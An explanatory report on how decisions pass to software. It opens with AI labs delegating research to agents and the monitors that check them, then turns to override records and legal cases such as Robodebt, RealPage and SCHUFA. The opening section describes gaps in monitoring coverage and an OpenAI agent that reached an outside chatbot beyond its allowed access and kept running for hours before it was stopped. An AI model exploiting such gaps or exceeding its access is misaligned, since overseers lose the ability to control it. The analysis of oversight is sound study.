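AI companies also use agents for their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2026) collects what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed about this. In the paper, "Handoff" means the gradual delegation of all AI research and development to agents, which is much broader than the transfer of a single task.

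In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic measured this on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. AI leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. More than 90% of the work was at or above the level where AI does large parts under close human direction. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

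*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages in July and sorted them into categories. Claude then analyzed how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. Claude may misjudge its own contribution, but a grading error would have to be enormous to explain the whole rise since February.

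The 26% figure measures who did the work. By definition, people still approved the output, but the figure doesn't show how often they read it closely enough to have stopped a mistake. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic document acknowledging that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

This delegation is largely deliberate. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this speeds up its work. It is less clear whether anyone chose the pace. The share could rise from 1% to 26% through thousands of separate decisions to let Claude handle one more task, and a manager who approved the general direction might not have chosen 26%.

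Agents still have to wait for people, which suggests that people have some real control. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions at the company spend about 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there. The refund shop's hold rule also makes work wait for a person, and Anthropic has the same reasons as the shop to shorten the wait by removing that person.

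### 100,000 flags and 50 readers' cases

Anthropic checks its internal agents with two systems. The first reviews actions before they happen and can block them. In August it examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. The second reads transcripts of what agents did and flags about 100,000 a week, of which people read roughly 50.

Safety staff read one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. The system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, and from that rate Pistillo and colleagues estimate that agents produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. Safety staff would then read about one in every one to two million transcripts overall. OpenAI's figures imply that it escalates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding transcripts for review.

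These ratios understate human oversight. Engineers see some of the work their agents do, and other engineers review code before it goes into use. A safety team also gains little from reading thousands of routine transcripts if its filters reliably pick out the worst ones. But Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate the steps in which AI summarises the flagged transcripts and people review them. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the 50 transcripts that reach people are the ones that most need review. The figures also cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

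Leaving most flags to software is delegation as long as someone at Anthropic decided to do it and could raise the number of transcripts people read each week from 50 to 500. It could stop being delegation without a change of policy. If the agents' output doubled and people still read 50 transcripts a week, the software would settle twice as many cases alone. The refund clerks lost a larger share of decisions in the same way when volume doubled before Christmas.

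Reading transcripts afterwards can't prevent an agent's action, though it can help a reviewer repair the damage or tighten a rule. Anthropic says that its reviews almost always happen within a week, and within a few days early in a model's deployment.

The loss of control through delay is easiest to see when an agent is still running. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that. The agent continued for those hours because nothing stopped it while people worked out what to do, not because OpenAI had decided to let it.

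Pistillo and colleagues call this gap a window of temporary, unintentional Handoff. Most of the delay came after a person had started looking, so a faster monitor would have saved 15 minutes at best. Pausing the run as soon as a reviewer opened the case would have saved far more time. But this would also pause runs needlessly whenever a flag turned out to be false, so a company with 100,000 flags a week could practically do it only for the most serious ones.

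A surge of flags could make the delay much longer. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that at 50 transcripts a week, people would need 100 weeks to clear 5,000 flags from a single incident. They concede that a company could speed up review in an emergency. The figure of 50 is also how many transcripts Anthropic's filters send to people each week, which may be well below how many those people could read. Even at ten times the speed, the last flag would wait ten weeks.

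### Decisions that people still make

People still make the most consequential decisions in AI research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, staff at the leading companies set the broad direction of research, and senior people or committees decide whether to take steps such as releasing a model. In some cases, though, agents are taking on more of the decisions. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction.

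It is also unclear which decisions the companies intend to keep for people. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions" as agents do more of its research, but it hasn't named them. If the decisions aren't listed, an agent could take one over without anyone noticing that a person used to make it.

A human signature does not prove that a person made the decision. An executive who approves a release may rely on tests that agents designed, ran and summarised. Pistillo and colleagues worry that such approval could become a formality, and propose testing whether approvers reject deliberately flawed proposals.

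Outsiders have had only limited success in checking the companies' figures. METR, an independent evaluator, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams, so that they can check figures such as the 26% and the 50 transcripts a week.

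## Records of how often staff overrule decision software

Police forces, child-welfare agencies, courts and hospitals used decision software long before coding agents existed. Many keep records of what the software recommended and what staff then did, covering thousands of real decisions, some with lives at stake. But like an approval rate, an override rate is hard to interpret without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

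### A risk level that officers can only raise

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack the same woman again. It began in 2007 and covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. When a woman reports abuse, an officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, such as threats and the use of weapons. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection the woman gets. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, a woman at "extreme" risk gets police protection around the clock.

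Spanish police officers reportedly leave VioGén's risk level unchanged about 95% of the time. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a syndicated New York Times article, presents this figure as the newspaper's own finding. But the BBC and *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, attribute it to a 2014 study, so it may describe what officers did more than a decade ago, with an older questionnaire. The interior ministry has seldom given academics access to VioGén's data, and Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC there are no good answers about how officers use the tool.

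The figure is hard to interpret even for the period it covers. Eticas at one point describes it as 95% of officers, but it is a share of cases. Every officer might have changed one level in 20, or a few officers might have made nearly all the changes.

Some disagreements also go unrecorded because, according to Eticas, officers could raise a level but not lower it. If an officer thought a level was too high, the case still counted as agreement. This limit may not have applied when the 95% figure was collected. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case that reached a Spanish court, in which officers lowered the software's rating from "low" to "not appreciated", then the lowest level, without making further inquiries. This override is no better evidence of careful judgement than leaving the level unchanged would have been.

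However, the override rate leaves out much of the officers' influence, because their answers determine the level. Under the current protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025* from Spain's Ministry of the Interior (2025), officers have up to 72 hours to redo the form as often as necessary before sending the file to court. Only the last version becomes the official assessment. If an officer learns on the second day that the man has used a weapon and corrects the form, the level may rise without anyone overriding it.

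The system has changed a good deal since 2014. A new platform, VioGén-2, came into use in October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025). The current protocol took effect in mid-2025 and abolishes the "not appreciated" level, partly because some women in that group later suffered serious attacks. Officers still can't lower a level, and they can raise one only because of warning signs that the form doesn't cover.

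A one-way override makes sense if underestimating the danger is the worse mistake. But officers can't correct a form that overestimates risk, so its designers have to. Their choices affect many cases at once. In 2021, the level that the ministry has now abolished covered 45% of active cases.

The protocol also limits how long police may rely on an old assessment. After the first reassessment, officers must reassess women at extreme risk within 72 hours, those at high risk within seven days and those at medium risk within 30 days. The BBC reports that VioGén rated a woman named Lina at medium risk in January 2025. Three weeks later, before her 30-day follow-up was due, she died in a fire that her ex-partner allegedly started. The current protocol requires the first reassessment of a medium-risk case within 15 days, though nobody can know whether an earlier reassessment would have changed the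 outcome for Lina.

### What call workers did when the score was wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault created something close to a seeded test. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, software has used county records to give most calls a score from 1 to 20. During the period studied, it labelled an investigation "mandatory" if the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or higher. A worker could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

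The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had calculated some scores from incomplete histories. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores the model should have produced. The study analysed 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 in which the workers had a choice.

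Workers overrode the label on 34% of the calls labelled mandatory by not investigating them. When the label was wrong, they overrode it 43% of the time. The gap between correctly and wrongly labelled calls is somewhat wider than these nine percentage points, because the 34% includes the wrongly labelled calls.

The workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Social workers who visited the families opened a case in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that score range.

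Scores that were too high caused more trouble. Outside the top band, workers investigated calls with these scores about as often as calls with accurate scores. More than half of the calls wrongly labelled "mandatory" also led to an investigation. Some of those investigations may have been right, since a caller can describe something alarming that isn't in county records.

The workers investigated about 45% of all calls both before and after the software was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among calls that the model rated as mandatory when it worked correctly, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, so the workers hadn't simply ignored the software.

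De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers caught some of the errors. The workers heard the call themselves and could open the original records, which still contained the history the software had missed. They had also learned to do the job without a score. But workers hired after 2016 may never get the same practice, so the county can't assume they would do as well.

The display may have mattered too, because it showed only the score. A breakdown of the score might have exposed the fault by showing a zero for a family with a long history. It might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records. The study can't show whether the display mattered, because every worker saw the same kind.

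The recalculated scores may also be wrong, because De-Arteaga and colleagues worked them out later, when some facts in the files had changed, such as which adult was the suspected abuser. If an investigation added information that raised a score, the original would look too low, and the worker who ordered the investigation would appear to have caught an error. They expect such changes to have mattered less than the fault. Still, among calls that should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. That is impressive if the recalculated scores are right, but it would also be expected if some of them reflected what investigators found.

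### Judges who kept control

Kentucky judges departed from the recommended default much more often than Spanish police did. When the state made risk assessment mandatory in pretrial release decisions, the default for defendants at low or moderate risk became release without money bail. Stevenson and Doleac report in an American Constitution Society brief (2018) that the median judge followed this default for only 37% of these defendants.

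If every judge had followed the default, the release rate in this group would have risen by 37 percentage points, but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%. The release rate is higher than the 37% who got the default from the median judge, presumably because it also includes people who paid bail. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and that judges faced no oversight of how they used the scores and no penalty for ignoring them.

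The judges clearly kept real authority, but they didn't necessarily use it well. A 2019 study by Albright, which both The Intercept and De-Arteaga and colleagues describe, found that judges overrode moderate-risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, which widened the gap across the state. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable racial difference in how Allegheny's workers followed the model, so overriding software doesn't have to increase disparities.

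Kentucky's records make it difficult to tell which overrides were mistakes. When a judge follows the default and releases someone, the court learns whether that person returns for trial, but when a judge overrides it by setting bail the defendant can't pay, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned. Judges who are too cautious therefore get little feedback from individual cases, while releasing the wrong person may be reported in the newspaper.

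Fear of blame can't fully explain the difference between Kentucky and Spain, because police officers also have reason to fear leaving a risk level too low. The difference may also depend on who has to do the extra work. A police force that raises a woman's risk level has to provide the additional protection, whereas a judge who sets bail doesn't have to run the jail. Eticas notes that VioGén's developers set the boundaries between levels partly to match the resources available. Another possible explanation is that judges are used to exercising independent discretion. The two sets of records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

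### Numbers already filled in

Hospital software often fills in part of a doctor's order in advance, including the number of tablets. In a 2018 paper, Chiu and colleagues studied a group of hospitals that lowered the default number of opioid tablets prescribed after medical procedures from 30 to 12. The median prescription fell from 30 tablets to 20.

Before the default was lowered from 30 tablets to 12, about 40% of prescriptions were for exactly the default number, compared with about 25% afterwards. Doctors overrode the lower default more often, even though they also prescribed fewer tablets. A doctor who changes 12 to 20 has overridden the default, but might have left the number at 30 if the form had started there. Override rates miss this influence because they count the doctor's choice as independent of the default.

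Doctors may also have been growing more cautious about opioids for other reasons, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule that out. To address this, Montoy and colleagues (2020) randomly varied the default in two emergency departments. Each extra tablet in the default added about 0.19 tablets to the average prescription, so raising it from 5 to 15 would add about two. The same average could arise if one doctor in five always accepted the default, or if every doctor adjusted slightly towards it. In the first case a hospital could talk to a few doctors, while in the second it would have to choose the default very carefully.

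A poor default can also cause medication errors. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, a state agency that analyses hospitals' reports of errors and near misses, reviewed such cases in 2013. In some, staff had left a standard dose or time in place when the patient needed a different one. In others, the software replaced a value staff had entered or filled in a field they had left blank.

When software replaces a value that someone entered, it overrides that person's decision, even if they were present, unhurried and careful. If the order still carries the clinician's name, anyone who reads it later will probably assume that the clinician chose the dose. Error reports can't show how often this happens because they include only the errors that somebody noticed.

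### Dismissed alerts and accepted prompts

Hospital software also interrupts doctors with alerts, for example when a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, depending on the study, and rates near 90% are common. Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts. Both groups are usually clicking the button that lets them carry on with their work, even though this means overriding the software in one case and approving its request in the other.

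The systems compare as follows, if "departing" means doing something other than what the software put forward.

| System | What the software puts forward | What departing from it takes | How often people depart |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | A risk level | Raising the level, which means more protection work | About 5% of cases (2014) |
| Allegheny hotline | A "mandatory" investigation | A supervisor's approval | 34% of labelled calls |
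| Kentucky courts | Release without money bail | A different order from the judge | About two-thirds, for the median judge |
| Drug safety alerts | A warning against an order | Dismissing the alert | 49% to 96% of alerts |
| Claude Code prompts | A command to approve | Rejecting the command and redirecting the agent | 3% of prompts |

A simple explanation is that people do whatever takes the least effort. Dismissing an alert takes a click, while heeding it may mean finding another drug and rewriting the order. Users can also approve an agent's command with a click, but if they reject it, they have to work out what the agent should do instead. This also fits VioGén, where leaving the automated level alone creates no extra work. Eticas cites an observation that officers relied on that level more when the pandemic increased their workload, though it has no data on how this affected the women.

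Effort explains the overrides in Allegheny less well. Call workers had to ask a supervisor to decline a "mandatory" investigation, and they still did so for a third of the labelled calls. Somebody else visits the family, so declining doesn't save the call worker that work, though investigations may take far more work overall than a supervisor's signature, and the county may have had only enough staff to investigate some families. In Kentucky, setting bail probably takes a judge no less effort than releasing the defendant. Blame, habit or a different view of the risk would explain the judges' choices better.

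If blame counts as a kind of effort, the theory can fit any result. To test it fairly, researchers would have to state in advance which action takes less work, then change only that. The randomised opioid trial comes closest. It changed the default quantity, which doctors could accept without typing, and the quantity they prescribed moved in the same direction by about a fifth as much. Some of that shift may have come from doctors who took the default as medical advice, so effort had an effect but probably explains only a small part of how much they prescribed.

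Another explanation for why doctors dismiss alerts and users approve prompts is that continuing is usually the right choice. Many hospital alerts warn of risks the doctor already knows about, so a doctor who read every alert carefully might still dismiss most of them. The same may be true of prompts, since Claude Code's users reject its plans far more often than its prompts, even though rejecting a plan also creates work.

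Finding out whether overrides are right requires examining individual cases. Nanji and colleagues (2014) did this for drug alerts in outpatient clinics, where doctors had overridden about half of more than 150,000 alerts. Reviewers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate, but the share varied greatly between types of alert.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
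|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Out of every 1,000 alerts of each type, doctors would have wrongly overridden about 62 allergy alerts and 686 kidney alerts. If they had judged each alert on its merits, they would have heeded the kidney alerts far more often. They may not have done so because adjusting a dose for poor kidney function takes some calculation, because they lacked knowledge, or because they had got used to dismissing alerts after seeing many unnecessary allergy warnings. A hospital that tracked only override rates would have seen 77% and 78%, and would have had no reason to look at the kidney alerts first.

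## Public inquiries and court cases about default decisions

Public inquiries and courts can compel officials and companies to hand over internal documents and answer questions. They can therefore often find out why an organisation set up its software as it did, which override rates can't show. An inquiry makes findings after hearing evidence, but a complaint in a lawsuit gives only one side's allegations, and a settlement sets out what a company must do in future, usually without a ruling on whether the allegations were true.

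### Robodebt and the unanswered letter

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Services Australia, which pays those benefits, dates the scheme's first pilot to early 2015 and its last version to late 2019. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. According to Information Age, the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments by averaging each person's tax office total over the year.

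Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her A$26,000 in earnings averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, including the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software would calculate that she was overpaid A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights, and she would get a bill for A$5,850 when she owed nothing.

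Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax data was only a reason to investigate. A compliance officer could contact the person and ask the employer for payroll records showing what the person had earned each fortnight. In the automated version that began in 2016, software sent the letters and calculated the debts, and the department largely stopped asking employers for records. Recipients had to prove their own earnings, sometimes from jobs they had left years before.

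The figure that the software used depended on what the recipient did.

| What the recipient did | Income used to calculate the debt |
|---|---|
| Entered the amounts earned in each fortnight | The amounts entered |
| Confirmed the yearly total without breaking it down | The average |
| Did not reply | The average |

The no-response rule decided the cases in the last row. The first letters gave people 21 days to reply. After that, the software used the average in place of the missing evidence, turned the mismatch into a debt, and often added a 10% fee. No officer had to be satisfied that the person owed the money.

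Failing to reply was poor evidence of a debt, since some people never got the letter. Deanna Amato learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund, because the department had written to her old address. The department had claimed more than A$2,500, but the debt came to A$1.48 when it finally obtained her payroll records.

In the refund shop, a payment goes out when a clerk doesn't respond. Under Robodebt, the person who would have to pay was the one who had to respond, and no staff member had to look at the case. Holding each debt until an officer had seen payslips would have prevented Amato's bill, but it would have required many officers. By Christmas 2016, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, about as many cases as staff had previously handled in a year. Even if a proper check took only an hour, that volume would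 have occupied more than 500 people full time.

### Who was responsible for Robodebt

Australian social security law let the secretary of the department, its most senior official, arrange for a computer program to make decisions. Formal authority stayed with the secretary, because the law treated each of those decisions as the secretary's own. Amato's debt was therefore legally the secretary's decision, although no official had considered whether she owed it.

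Officials had chosen the averaging method and the rule for people who didn't reply, so in one sense they kept authority over the whole class of cases, like the manager who lets the refund system pay small claims automatically. Unlike the officials, the manager had the power to make that choice. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that the proposed averaging didn't comply with the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that the proposal put to ministers in 2015 left out the need to change the law. The ministers who approved it lacked a fact that might well have changed their decision.

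Robodebt shows how a default can keep producing decisions after people have good reason to doubt it. It is a poor example of people losing control without anyone choosing it, because somebody decided to remove the officers' checks.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme examined the roles of lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, and concluded that these outside checks on the scheme either failed or could not work. Tribunal members overturned individual debts that relied on averages, but the department didn't appeal those decisions to the tribunal's higher level, where rulings were public. Each decision therefore corrected only one case, and the software kept sending the same letters to other people.

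The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the Australian Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The court's decision concerned Amato's debt. The government had conceded that this debt was invalid, so the court made its declaration by consent, without a contested trial. According to an overview of the inquiry by APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator, the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay former recipients a further A$475 million in compensation.

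The inquiry's July 2023 report found that Robodebt produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act. In a passage quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the report also described people "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

### RealPage and the easier button

RealPage is a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. They alleged that competing landlords shared confidential data through the software and used it to align their rents, in breach of antitrust law. To support this, the amended complaint details how RealPage allegedly got landlords to follow its recommendations (Justice Department, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, 2025).

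According to the complaint, property managers received a recommended rent each morning for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments). They could accept it, keep the previous day's rent or enter another figure. They could accept many recommendations at once, but they had to decline each one separately and give a written business reason beyond preferring a different price. If a RealPage pricing adviser disagreed with the reason, the dispute went to the landlord's regional manager, who was usually the property manager's boss.

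A property manager with 20 floor plans could therefore accept every recommendation in one step or write up to 20 explanations that a supervisor might see. One client objected that RealPage had "almost" made it hard to do anything but accept. The complaint also says that RealPage called its advisers part of a system of "checks and balances". These checks applied when people departed from the software's recommendations, so managers had little reason to look hard for a bad one.

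Landlords could also turn on auto-accept, which approved any recommendation within set limits. The default limits were a change of 3% in a day and 8% in a week, so a $2,000 rent could rise by $60 in a day or $160 in a week without a person approving it. Neither limit capped the total rise over several weeks. Four successive weekly rises of 8% would take the rent to about $2,721, though the software would be unlikely to recommend them in an ordinary market.

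RealPage allegedly told its staff to confirm that auto-accept was on when a new client joined. If a landlord didn't want it, advisers were to suggest turning it on with limits of 0%, so that it never accepted a change. An adviser then only had to persuade the landlord to widen the limits. The Justice Department quotes training material that describes building trust until clients let auto-accept run with "very wide parameters".

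RealPage's own figures for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023, as given in the complaint, can make landlords look either independent or compliant.

| How close the final rent was to the recommendation | Share of rents |
|---|---|
| Within 1%, which RealPage counted as acceptance | 40% to 50% |
| Within 2.5% | Nearly 60% |
| Within 5% | More than 85% |

Landlords declined at least half of RealPage's recommendations by the company's own definition. The complaint counts rents within wider bands of the recommendation as partial acceptance and cites them as evidence of the software's influence. That is plausible, since a manager who would otherwise have chosen $2,000 may settle on $2,060 after seeing a recommendation of $2,100, much as doctors' prescriptions moved towards a default number of tablets. But the 85% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if most recommendations differed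 only slightly from the previous day's rent, a manager who ignored the software and left the rent unchanged would also have been within 5%. Measuring the software's influence would require knowing what managers would have charged without a recommendation.

According to the complaint, a manager who declined every recommendation still published prices that partly depended on those recommendations or the data behind them. After someone set the rent for a floor plan, the software calculated prices for individual apartments and lease lengths. For landlords who used one common setting, that calculation used data about when competitors' leases would end.

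RISMedia (2025) reports that RealPage has consistently denied breaking the law and said that it had already made or planned the changes in the settlement. In 2024 its lawyer Stephen Weissman told reporters that the company believed strongly in "the legality of our products", according to Bisnow's *RealPage*. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that, when it settled, RealPage complained of "misinformation" about its software and argued that its use of landlords' data had led to lower rents. Landlords could always refuse a recommendation, and the acceptance figures suggest that they often did. The complaint's narrower point about authority is that a manager who is free to refuse may still be less likely to do so when refusing takes longer and may involve the boss.

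### What the settlement changed

The parties proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. Most of the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) restricts RealPage's use of competitors' confidential data, but several terms deal with who decides the rent.

| Practice alleged in the complaint | Term of the settlement |
|---|---|
| Auto-accept came with default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week | Each user must set the limits, including the largest rise or fall |
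| Declining took longer and needed a written reason | RealPage may not discourage or impede overrides, though landlords may keep records of their reasons |
| Advisers pressed landlords to accept | RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting, or its staff for getting them to accept |
| Recommendations never fell below the market's lowest rent but could exceed its highest | Landlords must be able to let recommendations go as far below the range as above it |

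Under another term, limits on how much a recommendation may change from one day to the next must be the same for rises and falls, and the landlord must choose the percentage. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says these changes will promote independent decisions and let renters benefit when the market falls.

The auto-accept term requires someone at the landlord to choose what happens when nobody responds, when previously they could leave RealPage's rule in place. A landlord who considers the market and allows changes of up to 2% a day has delegated a defined set of small decisions. But the settlement doesn't require narrow limits or regular reviews, so another landlord could enter 50%, forget about it and hand over almost every decision, much like a developer whose allow rule covers any Python command. RealPage's advisers may still discuss software settings with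 individual landlords, and some landlords will probably enter whatever figure an adviser mentions.

Symmetrical limits stop the software from favouring rent rises when the manager does nothing. That matters to renters, who can't see the settings or override the software. The limits don't give the manager any more say over a particular rent.

The court has approved the settlement, the legal news service Law360 reported on 19 May 2026 (Dixon (2026), *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The government first had to answer eight public comments, including the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), which questioned the deal. It published its response on 8 May in the Justice Department's *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026). The terms last seven years, though the government may end them after four, and a monitor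 will check compliance for about the first three.

According to the Justice Department, the court only had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest, and judges give the government broad discretion over this. Approval therefore doesn't mean the judge found the allegations true. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and, as Fortune (2025) notes, paid no damages to the federal government.

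Other parts of the dispute have continued:

- WSOC-TV, a station in Charlotte, confirmed after the approval that North Carolina's own case was still active. States have also asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal disposes of their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.
- In July 2026 the government proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, a landlord that manages more than 240,000 apartments. Under the terms in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the company may not use pricing software that relies on other landlords' confidential data.
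- A federal judge in Tennessee allowed five attorneys general to seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not compensation for residents whom private settlements already covered (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).
- In October 2026 the court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in a class action by renters, as Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports.
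- A judge in Washington, D.C., cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the city's lawsuit, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

None of these outcomes settles whether RealPage made it unfairly hard to decline a recommendation. If one of the remaining cases goes to trial, the trial could settle that question.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving such a score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only general information and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The dispute reached the EU Court of Justice, which ruled on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21.

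The outcome of the case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

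SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score, and that an employee of the lender had the formal authority to approve or refuse the contract. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculation that largely determines what someone else does.

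The court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but wouldn't have to give the explanation the law requires for automated decisions. By treating the score itself as a decision, the court made SCHUFA responsible for giving that explanation.

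This comes close to asking who has real authority. A loan officer may have the formal right to approve someone with a low score, but if that almost never happens, the score determines the outcome. The German court that referred the case had said that a low score led to a refusal in almost every instance. The EU court's ruling on the law is binding, but it relied on that account of German lenders without establishing that it was accurate.

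The judgment gives no percentage at which a lender starts to draw strongly on a score, and a high refusal rate alone wouldn't prove that a lender does so. Cases where the score and an applicant's payslips conflict are more useful. If staff regularly approve applicants with good payslips and bad scores, they still have real authority. Allegheny County's faulty risk scores allowed roughly this comparison, but a bank would have to look for such cases on purpose.

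### When a person's involvement counts

After SCHUFA, companies have an incentive to show that a person has more influence on the decision than the score does, because the strict rules don't apply if a person genuinely makes the decision. The easiest way to do so is to add an approval button. European regulators had anticipated this problem in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

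The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that this review was much more than symbolic. A company that relies on human review may therefore have to prove that the review was substantive, and a log with an employee's name beside each case is weak proof of that.

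Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act also permits more automated decisions than the earlier law did, provided that people can learn about them, contest them and get a human to intervene. For many British organisations, the question is therefore more whether they must offer these safeguards than whether they may automate a decision.

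A right to human intervention afterwards is useful, but the software's decision still stands unless the person objects. Robodebt shows the danger of relying on objections alone. People could challenge their debts, but those who never got the letter didn't know they had anything to challenge.

To object effectively, people also need to understand the decision. In case C-203/22, which involved the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the applicant was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to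 a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

Such an explanation could help a reviewer as well as an applicant. A loan officer who learns that an old address lowered someone's score can check whether the address is right.

None of these European rules would have covered most of RealPage's recommendations, which set rents for groups of apartments and didn't assess individual tenants. Privacy law protects the person a decision is about. A landlord that gives up control over its own prices may have no complaint, and antitrust law applies only because of the alleged harm to competition.

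### Harmful cases and the missing denominator

Lawyers and governments choose cases because something went wrong, so three prominent cases can't show how often defaults cause harm. Suppose 1,000 public agencies each have a rule that decides a case when nobody replies, and three of those rules cause serious harm that leads to inquiries. Those inquiries would look the same whether ten of the 1,000 rules seriously harmed people or 500 did.

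Some kinds of harm are also more likely to reach an inquiry or a court. Robodebt sent bills to a large number of people, who could compare their experiences, find lawyers and join a class action. Customers who are wrongly paid €15 by a default won't sue, and neither will a family that never hears about a benefit it could have had. Defaults that work well are even less likely to lead to an inquiry or a court case.

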